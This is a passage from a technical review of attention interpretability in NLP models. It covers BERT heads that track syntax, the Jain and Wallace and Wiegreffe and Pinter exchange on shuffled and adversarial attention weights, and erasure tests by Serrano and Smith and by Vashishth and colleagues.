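The weights $\alpha_t$ are all positive, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a positive prediction. That depends on the sign of the term $\theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.7 and a term of −1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a term of 3. The score is −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, so the prediction is positive, although the word with 70% of the attention pushed it towards negative.

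Attention weights also don't measure how much the image as a whole contributes to a word. Xu and colleagues' model multiplied the weighted average by a second number, between 0 and 1, that it computed separately for each word. When that number is close to 0, the image contributes very little, but the weights still sum to 1 and the map still has a bright area.

### Heads that follow grammar

Transformers then supplied a more impressive kind of match. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT-base on newspaper text already labelled with grammatical relations. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training, whose prediction for a given word is the other word that receives the most weight. For each relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed-offset rule, such as "always choose the next word".

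In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar search over the 384 heads of BERT-Large, using a different collection of text. They added a second comparison with the same network given random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the two studies. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the labelling schemes differ and Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of each link.

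| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Best offset | BERT-Large, best head | Best offset | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" and its noun) | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Auxiliary and its verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| Adjective and its noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
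| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The result for direct objects is strong. In both studies, a head found the verb more than twice as often as the best offset did, although nobody trained BERT on grammatical labels. Clark and colleagues also found a head that linked a phrase to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% achieved by a simple system of hand-written rules.

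For adjectives, the lead over a fixed offset is only five to seven points. English adjectives usually stand just before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word would seem to have learned how adjectives relate to nouns. In "dull French film", it would correctly link "French" to "film" but wrongly link "dull" to "French". For the parts of compound nouns, the best head Clark and colleagues found scored 70.4%, compared with 70.2% for the fixed offset.

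No single head captured grammar as a whole. The best head in BERT-base identified the word that each word depends on 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the word to the right. Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from each head's weights, but the trees were not much better than a chain of neighbouring words, even though the researchers gave their method, but not the chain, the correct root of each tree.

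Combining heads worked better. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads together with standard word vectors, and it reached 77%. A classifier given word vectors and distances without BERT's attention reached 58%, and one given word vectors and an untrained BERT's attention reached 30%. BERT's attention weights therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, but extracting it takes a trained classifier, and a person looking at one heatmap sees only a small part of it.

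### Searching for the best head

A viewer like BertViz lets a user look through all the heads for one sentence, which makes it easy to find impressive matches by accident. Suppose a sentence has two direct objects, and each could attend to any of ten other words. A head that places its largest weight at random has a 1 in 100 chance of matching both objects to their verbs. With 144 such heads, the chance that at least one gets both right is $1 - 0.99^{144}$, or about 76%. With the 384 heads of BERT-Large, it is about 98%. When the user takes a screenshot of that head, a reader who doesn't know about the other heads will find the match striking.

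Testing on many sentences removes most of this effect, but not all. If every head had a true accuracy of 50% on some relation, luck alone would give the measured scores on 100 examples a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 144 independent heads would score about 63%. On 10,000 examples, the best head would score about 51%. Luck of this size could easily explain a lead of 0.2 points for compound nouns, but not a lead of 46 points for direct objects.

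The remedy is to choose the head on one set of sentences and report its accuracy on another. Clark and colleagues don't describe doing this for their single heads. Htut and colleagues' search partly makes up for this, because it used other text and a larger BERT, and the relations with high accuracy in the first study had high accuracy again. It doesn't confirm the accuracy of any particular head, because the two models have different heads.

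A fair baseline should also go through the same search as the heads. Clark and colleagues did this for position by reporting the best offset they found for each relation. Htut and colleagues searched an untrained network, which has no learned structure, and its highest scores over 15 relations ranged from 11% to 22%. A trained head that scored 20% on some relation would therefore need no special interpretation, even if it did far better than random guessing in a long sentence.

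The results also depend on what Clark and colleagues chose to report and how they scored it. Besides the ten most common relations, they included five because heads did well on them. For possessives, the standard labels mark the noun before the "'s", but the researchers counted their best head as correct when it picked the "'s" itself. They also ignored CLS and SEP when finding the largest weight, so a head can be scored as correct while giving most of its attention to SEP. They say this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads, but the score still doesn't measure how much weight the correct word received. They disclosed all of these choices and noted that their example heatmaps come from relations on which heads do particularly well.

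### Tracking a relation and causing an output

Suppose an attention head links objects to their verbs. In "I loved this film" and "I hated this film", it attends from "film" to "loved" in one and "hated" in the other. The two heatmaps could be identical apart from one column label, even though a sentiment classifier should give opposite verdicts. The head responds to grammar in this way whether or not the classifier uses its output for a particular review. Only an intervention on the word or the weight could establish that "hated" caused the negative verdict.

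Responding to Jain and Wallace, Clark and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand what information models learn, not to explain predictions. They considered it important to find that a head has learned a grammatical relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head in a later task.

Evidence from pruning, which means deleting heads, suggests that the two questions are separate but related. Clark and colleagues cite work by Michel and colleagues showing that many of BERT's heads can be removed without much loss in performance, so a pattern in a randomly chosen head may have little effect. They also cite Voita and colleagues, who pruned translation models and found that the important heads left at the end tended to have recognisable roles, such as tracking syntax or position. A recognisable pattern is thus some reason to suspect that a head matters to the model overall, but it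 doesn't identify the word that decided a particular prediction.

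## Jain and Wallace's tests and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In 2019 Jain and Wallace tested whether the words that a heatmap shades most darkly are responsible for the model's prediction. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently in the recurrent networks they tested. Later that year Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with objections to the second experiment and four tests of their own. Both pairs found that very different heatmaps can accompany the same prediction, but they disagreed about how easily this happens and what it proves.

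### The models and the tasks

The main model was the recurrent classifier with a single attention layer. Its recurrent part was a bidirectional LSTM, which keeps a running summary of the text in each direction and learns what to add and drop at each word.

For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word's embedding on its own. In these models, the vector for "waste" contains no information about the words around it.

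Seven of the tasks have two possible labels. In five of them, the model judges whether a sentence or a full film review is positive, whether a tweet mentions a bad reaction to a drug, whether a post is about baseball or hockey, or whether a news article is about world affairs or business. In the other two, it uses hospital discharge summaries to decide whether a patient has diabetes or whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic. The remaining tasks are answering questions about news articles and short artificial stories, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranges from 8 tokens for the simplest stories to 2,188 for the anaemia summaries.

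### Agreement with other measures of importance

To compare attention with other measures, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which shows how far two rankings of the same items agree. It looks at every pair of words and checks whether both measures put the same word first:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose the attention weights for "dull French film" are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and deleting each word in turn changes the output by 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05. Both measures rank "dull" first, but they order "French" and "film" differently. Two of the three word pairs are therefore in the same order and one is not, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

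The first comparison was with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if the input at one word changed slightly. Jain and Wallace kept the attention weights fixed while calculating them, so that the gradient answers a question about the heatmap as shown: how much does this word matter, given the attention it received? The second comparison was leave-one-out, which is erasure of one word at a time. To measure the change in the output, they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities:

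$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i}-\hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two classes, the distance is the change in either class's probability. If the probability of a positive review rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the distance is 0.02.

The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure for some of the tasks. Where there are two classes, the figures are for the class named first in brackets.

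| Task | LSTM, gradients | Averaging encoder, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (negative) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| IMDb film reviews (negative) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey (baseball) | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes (absent) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Questions on news articles | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stories needing two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

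If there are no ties, a τ of 0.44 means that attention and gradients rank two randomly chosen words of a review in the same order 72% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The averaging encoder's τ of 0.67 corresponds to about 84%.

Kendall's τ can be low even if attention and gradients agree about the few important words, because most words in a 179-word review hardly matter and the order of their tiny weights is largely noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, τ between those two measures was 0.2 to 0.25 higher than τ between either one and the LSTM's attention. Noise also can't easily explain why τ was so much higher for the averaging encoder on the same texts.

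The algebra of the two models accounts for much of that gap. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input $x_t$ at word $t$ is

$$\text{averaging: } \alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \qquad\qquad \text{LSTM: } \sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging model, a word affects the score only through its own vector, so its attention weight is a factor in its gradient and the two must agree to some extent. (Jain and Wallace make a similar remark in a footnote.) In the LSTM, a word also affects the hidden states of other words, and its gradient depends on the attention weights on all of them. Since a weight on a hidden state is no longer a weight on a single word, one would expect a low correlation between attention weights and gradients.

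### Shuffled weights

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace tested whether the prediction would change if the model attended to different words. They randomly reassigned the model's attention weights among the words of each text and recalculated the output from the same hidden states. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output.

In the review containing "what a waste of time", the model's output was 0.01, and shuffling the attention weights changed it by a median of 0.006. Across the tasks, Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word received a large share of the attention but shuffling barely changed the output. Someone shown the original heatmap for such a text would naturally credit the prediction to that word.

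The positive class in the diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient was diabetic, moving the attention elsewhere greatly changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few terms in a summary reliably indicate diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops sharply when the model doesn't attend to them.

### Searching for the most different heatmap

Random shuffling might miss the most revealing alternatives, so in their third experiment Jain and Wallace searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. They called these adversarial weights.

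They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with their average $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. It reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. In the earlier example, swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" changes the set from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, a divergence of 0.25. If a text has only two words, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them gives a divergence of 0.37.

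For each text, the search looked for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that solve

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha},\hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}),\hat{y}(\hat{\alpha}))\le\epsilon$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ are the original weights. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible outputs. In practice the program adjusted several candidate sets at once by small steps, rewarded them for differing from one another as well as from the original, and penalised any that moved the output past the limit.

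For many texts the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, the adversarial weights moved from "waste" to unrelated words, chiefly "was", and the output was still 0.01. The search was only slightly harder when the original weights were concentrated on one word. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception, since the only weights the program found that preserved the prediction were fairly similar to the originals.

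The limit of 0.01 allows larger changes in the model's score, the number that $\sigma$ converts to a probability, for some texts than for others. If the original output is 0.01, the new output can be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, so the score can take any value below about −3.9. An output of 0.5 can move only between 0.49 and 0.51, which keeps the score within 0.04 of zero. When a model is very confident, as it was about this review, changing the weights can therefore alter the score considerably without breaking the limit.

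### Why the prediction can stay the same

A small example shows how an encoder that mixes words can make the attention weights almost irrelevant. As before, the classifier's score is the sum of the terms $\theta \cdot h_t$, each multiplied by its weight. Both rows of the table below start from nearly the same output.

| What each vector contains | Terms for "dull", "French", "film" | Output with weights 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Output with weights 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
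|---|---|---|---|
| Its own word only | −7.3, 0, 0 | 0.007 | 0.34 |
| A summary of the phrase | −5.0, −4.8, −4.4 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

In the first row, only the vector for "dull" contains the negative sentiment, so moving attention away from it changes the prediction. In the second row, the LSTM has spread the negative sentiment over all three vectors, so any attention weights will produce a confident negative prediction.

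The word "dull" could still be the whole reason for the verdict in the second row. Deleting it and rerunning the LSTM might change all three terms. Moving the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed therefore tests whether the prediction needed the attention to fall on "waste", not whether that word was responsible for the prediction. In Jain and Wallace's review, the prediction did not need it. The experiment undermines the inference from a dark shade to a responsible word, but it doesn't rule out that the word was responsible.

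### The blog exchange

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their criticism as a blog post. They objected that "explanation" can mean several things, that rank correlation isn't always a suitable measure and needs baselines, and that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly without asking whether a model would ever compute such weights. Jain and Wiegreffe later summarised the post and the reply to it in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023).

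In their reply, Jain and Wallace agreed that rank correlation ignores the size of differences between scores and that a long tail of unimportant words can lower it. They admitted that they hadn't made clear enough their assumption that any explanation must be faithful. They also agreed that researchers should study the attention model as a whole, but asked why researchers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. They accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether we can tell from attention which one the model used.

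Jain and Wallace also changed the wording of their paper. In an early version, they wrote of the two heatmaps for the film review that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible". In the published version, they wrote only that a heatmap is misleading insofar as other weights would have given an equivalent prediction. They had first concluded that if different weights leave the output unchanged, it is hard to argue that the original weights provide a meaningful explanation. They later concluded that the original weights don't provide a unique explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that a revised version appeared after the online discussion and addressed some of their points, and their own paper responds to that version.

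### Two objections to the altered weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". An attention layer computes the weights, and that layer is trained together with the rest of the network. Overwriting the weights removes the connection to the model that made them look like an explanation. On this view, a fair adversary would be a complete model whose own attention layer produces the misleading weights.

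Treating each text separately also gave the search a lot of freedom. For an average IMDb review, it could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number, then start over for the next review. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded. They noted that shuffling the weights had less effect on question answering on news articles, the task with the most open-ended output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. They hold that attention provides an explanation, not necessarily the only one. If a review calls a film both "boring" and "a waste of time", either phrase is an adequate reason for a negative verdict. A heatmap that highlights one of them isn't wrong just because another heatmap could highlight the other.

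The comparison suits such a review better than it suits Jain and Wallace's example. Their alternative heatmap highlighted "was", which isn't a plausible reason for calling a film bad. Putting the weight on "was" could preserve the prediction because that word's hidden state contains information from other words, which a heatmap can't show.

### Uniform weights and different random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their four tests on six of the two-label tasks, using the same kind of LSTM. They left out the tweets, which were no longer available. In their conference slides, they list three conditions that attention should meet to count as a faithful explanation. The model should need attention to perform well, the attention weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should be useful outside the model that computed them.

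To test whether the models needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each in which every hidden state received the same weight. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
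| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

The models lost almost no performance on the baseball and news tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that shuffling weights on these tasks proves nothing about attention in general. They dropped both tasks from their later tests but kept the film sentences as a borderline case, although the loss there was only 0.001 larger than on the baseball task.

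The comparison shows that a task can be solved without learned attention. It doesn't quite show that the original model's predictions were independent of its attention weights, because a network trained with uniform weights can learn to compensate in its recurrent layers. For someone reading a heatmap of hockey posts, though, the practical lesson is much the same as Jain and Wallace's, that the weights may not explain the prediction.

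The test with random seeds provided a baseline for how much heatmaps vary between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce slightly different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per task from different seeds and measured how far their attention weights diverged from the base model's. On the film sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases varied widely from seed to seed, which made the large divergences that Jain and Wallace's search had found there less impressive.

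This result only partly helps the defenders of attention. If retraining produces a rather different heatmap for the same patient and the same prediction, the adversarial weights are no longer unusual, but the original heatmap also looks more like an accident of training. In their talk, Jain and Wiegreffe listed high variation between seeds as a possible argument against using the weights as a faithful explanation.

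### An adversary trained as a whole model

To meet their own objection about altered weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. Each adversary $a$ had to imitate the predictions of the base model $b$ while computing attention weights that differed from the base model's. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

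KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_t \alpha_{a,t}\ln(\alpha_{a,t}/\alpha_{b,t})$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's, relative to matching its predictions. The adversary used one set of parameters for all the texts, so it couldn't tailor its attention weights to each review separately.

They found such models for all four remaining tasks. For each task, the table lists the most accurate adversary whose weights diverged from the base model's by more than 0.4 on average.

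| Task | F1 of base model | F1 of adversary | Average change in prediction | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These figures slightly overstate the adversaries' performance, because Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the settings on the test data. The F1 scores are still close enough to show that an LSTM can be as accurate as the original and produce quite different heatmaps.

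Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against the divergence of the weights as λ increased. A steep early rise would mean that even small shifts in attention change the predictions a lot, which would support attention as an explanation. Most of the curves rose slowly, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's per-text search had reached larger divergences with much smaller changes in prediction, so Wiegreffe and Pinter said that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated the effect.

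Their example is an IMDb review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The base model and both kinds of adversary gave it a positive score above 0.998. The per-text search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

The full results look worse for attention than this example does. On IMDb, the predictions of an adversary trained only to imitate the base model (λ = 0) differed from the base model's by 0.011 on average. With λ at 0.001, the difference was 0.022 and the attention divergence had reached 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, while the F1 score stayed at 0.905. Nearly replacing the heatmap therefore added about one percentage point to the average difference in prediction. In their later talk, Jain and Wiegreffe allowed for this reading too, noting that the predictions differed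 little even where the curve looked steep.

The diabetes task was different. At the same λ, its adversary's F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690, and for patients with diabetes the curve had nearly the shape that would support attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's exception therefore held up under Wiegreffe and Pinter's stricter method.

### Attention weights as guides for a simpler network

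In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the LSTM's weights were useful in another model. They built a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbours and combines the results using fixed weights supplied from outside. If the LSTM's weights mark the words that bear on the label, the simple network should perform well with them.

The table gives its F1 score with four kinds of weights. The adversarial weights come from LSTMs trained with λ at 0.001, and the last column shows how well those LSTMs did on their own.

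| Task | Uniform | Learned by the simple network | From the base LSTM | From the adversary | Adversarial LSTM itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Film sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

On every task, the simple network performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary and captures a kind of word importance that doesn't depend on one model. The adversarial weights worked poorly, and on both film tasks they did worse than uniform weights.

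Anaemia was the exception, with a score of 0.932 from the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, which contain many more positive than negative cases and a handful of words that tend to indicate the positive ones. A trained model's focus on those words is hard to replace, and the adversary's weights were closer to the base model's than on the other tasks, with a divergence of 0.58.

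This result is good evidence that trained attention tends to find informative words, but weaker evidence that a heatmap explains what the LSTM did. The simple network is a different model, and weights that pick out informative words can help it whether or not the LSTM relied on those words. The weights may also carry information about context, since the LSTM computed them after reading the whole text.

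On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 when it used the LSTM's attention weights. The LSTM must therefore get much of its accuracy from information that its recurrent layers have mixed into the hidden states. A heatmap of its weights would mislead a reader about which words matter, and its accuracy would give no reason to suspect this. Ordinary training produced more sensible weights, but a model's user needs a check like this one to know that.

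### What each side accepted

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing. They confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model's decisions. They accepted that requiring a unique explanation is well defined if the aim is to understand how inputs lead to outputs. In their view, the requirement fails only if the aim is a plausible rationale. People should then judge the rationales, which Jain and Wallace had not asked anyone to do.

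In the published version of their paper, Jain and Wallace admitted that their adversarial weights may be unlikely under the parameters of the attention layer, which is close to the objection that attention isn't a primitive. They accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They still thought a model should highlight all of them, but conceded that highlighting one sufficient explanation could be reasonable. They did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth for importance, and said that how strongly attention should correlate with these measures is "admittedly subjective".

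In 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe said that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the task and the model. They added that there is no ground truth for checking faithfulness, so researchers have to persuade others that their tests are meaningful.

### Which premises survive

Jain and Wallace's first premise, that a faithful heatmap should agree with gradients and leave-one-out, is doubtful as a general rule because both measures have faults. If a review calls a film "awful" and "terrible", deleting either word may change the prediction very little, so leave-one-out can give both a low score even though together they determine the prediction. A heatmap that correctly highlighted both would then disagree with leave-one-out. The difference between the two encoders is stronger evidence. Attention agreed much better with these measures when each vector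 contained one word than when the LSTM mixed words together. This supports the narrower conclusion that, in a recurrent model, the shade over a word doesn't reliably show that word's importance.

The premise that different weights should change the prediction also survives in a narrower form. Jain and Wallace's experiment showed that the output layer would often have made nearly the same prediction with other weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries showed that a model can learn to produce quite different ones. Neither result establishes that the original model could easily have attended elsewhere, because Jain and Wallace overwrote its weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model. But a reader who says "the verdict was negative because the model attended to this word" is claiming that the attention made a difference, and for many texts in these tasks it made almost none.

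The claim that only one explanation can be right does not hold, and Jain and Wallace themselves abandoned it. Their follow-up question, whether attention shows which of several possible causes the model used, is still a good one. The guide test doesn't answer it, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say earlier work left the underlying causal question largely unanswered.

Results on the diabetes and anaemia tasks suggest that attention heatmaps in such models are most trustworthy when a few words determine the label and the model loses accuracy without learned attention, because the weights are then harder to replace. A user can test for the second condition by retraining with uniform weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. This exchange concerns only recurrent models with one attention layer, on mostly two-label tasks. Serrano and Smith removed attended inputs to see what changed. For some transformers,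 researchers have a stronger argument, which is that different weights can give exactly the same output.

The four researchers later wrote a paper together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) describes heatmaps over the original words as misleading explanations when the model has already mixed those words together. It proposes a method called FRESH, which can use attention weights without treating them as an explanation. A BERT-based model is trained on the whole task and gives every word an importance score, for example from its attention weights. A simple rule then keeps only the highest-scoring words or passage, and a separate classifier learns to predict the label from that snippet alone.

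The classifier can use only the words in the snippet, so the snippet is a faithful explanation of its decision even if the attention weights that selected it were not. Jain and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods that trained the selecting and classifying parts together. This guarantee of faithfulness covers only the classifier, and doesn't explain why the first model, which read the whole text, chose those words. It also doesn't show which words within the snippet decided the outcome, and for the film reviews the snippet contained 30% of the text.

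## Removing attended inputs, and how the answer depends on the task

In 2019, independently of Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith tested attention by removing items instead of moving weights around. If a heatmap ranks items by importance, removing the darkest ones should change the model's decision sooner than removing others. This held only loosely in their models, though more so when the encoder mixed words together less before the attention layer. Other researchers then found that whether attention weights explain predictions also depends on the task.

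### Erasure at the attention layer

Deleting a word from a text and rerunning the model changes the encoder's output for the other words as well as the attention weights. To study the attention layer by itself, Serrano and Smith kept the encoder's output fixed and set an item's attention weight to zero. This is an easier test for attention to pass, because the weights only have to rank the vectors that the layer combines by importance, even if those vectors no longer correspond to single words.

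They then divided the remaining weights by their sum so they added up to 1 again. In the "dull French film" example, removing "dull" raises the weights of "French" and "film" from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. Without this step, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and that shrinkage might itself change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible ratings. The flat models had one attention layer over all the words, while the hierarchical models applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models they removed whole sentences.

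In their first test, Serrano and Smith compared removing the item with the largest attention weight to removing a random item. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But the two effects were often almost the same size, even when the top item had 0.4 more weight than the random one. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is partly expected, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. But these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer, and Serrano and Smith found it startling that removing the top one so seldom changed the label.

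In the second test, they removed items in order of attention until the label changed. Ideally they would have compared the result with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, but even a text with 20 items has over a million possible sets, too many to search. Instead, they compared it with the results of three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

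Attention often did better than the random order and much worse than the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals than attention for over half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention was. In the flat models with recurrent encoders, the label often did not change until a large share of the words had been removed, although only a few of the hundreds of words had large attention weights. In those cases, a heatmap would have highlighted a few words that could be removed without changing the label.

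### Why gradient times attention does better

The gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight estimates how much the output would change if that weight grew slightly. In the simple classifier with a score of $\sum_t \alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$, the gradient for item $t$ is proportional to $\theta\cdot h_t$, so the weight times the gradient is proportional to what the item adds to the score. The table shows an invented text with three items and a score of 0.27, which means a positive prediction.

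| Item | Weight | Term | Weight × term | Score if only this item is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −1 | −0.70 | 3.23 |
| B | 0.29 | 3 | 0.87 | −0.85 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The attention ranking starts with A, which counts against the prediction, so removing it raises the score. Removing B next leaves only C and a score of 10. The gradient ranking starts with C, which has a large term but almost no weight, and it takes two removals to make the score negative. The product ranking starts with B, and removing B alone makes the score negative.

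With two labels and no constant term in the final layer, removing the items with the largest products first provably changes a positive prediction with the fewest removals. Removing items subtracts their products from the score, and rescaling the other weights multiplies what is left by a positive number, which can't change its sign. Ranking by the product is therefore bound to do well in this kind of test. Serrano and Smith's models had five or ten labels, so the proof covers them only approximately. In their tests, ranking by the product often, but not always, took slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient.

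Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity (how much a change in the input would change the output) from saliency (how much the actual input contributed). A gradient measures sensitivity, and a gradient multiplied by the input measures saliency. An attention weight measures neither, because it leaves out the vector it multiplies. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine gradients with attention generally perform better than attention alone.

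### How far the encoder reaches

Serrano and Smith also varied how far each word's vector could draw on other words. With a convolutional encoder, which reaches at most two words to either side, the flat models changed their decisions after far fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, the number of removals fell much further, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention matched other measures much better in averaging models than in LSTMs. The product ranking still often needed the fewest removals, since a weight doesn't show whether its vector supports or opposes the decision, even when that vector represents a single word.

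The flat models, which had no encoder, were more readable but 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent versions, depending on the dataset.

### One text or two

Most of these experiments used tasks with a single input text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, added translation and tasks with two input texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained new models with uniform attention weights, and separately made the weights of already trained models uniform. The table gives BLEU for translation and accuracy in percent for the other tasks.

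| Task | Learned weights | Trained with uniform weights | Made uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World or business news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| IMDb film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions on news articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| English-German translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

In their test, Wiegreffe and Pinter only trained new models with uniform weights, and these hardly needed learned attention for film reviews. The IMDb row shows that a model that has already learned to use attention loses 6.3 points without it. Its weights therefore had some effect on its predictions, though far less than in the tasks with two texts.

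Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the weights are computed from. With a single text, each weight depends on that position's hidden state and on learned parameters that are the same for every text. They argue that attention then acts only as a gate controlling how much of each position gets through, and that its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. With two texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other. A gate can still affect predictions, though. In Jain and Wallace's diabetes task, which also has a single text, changing the weights changed many predictions. The measurements in the table are better evidence than the gating argument.

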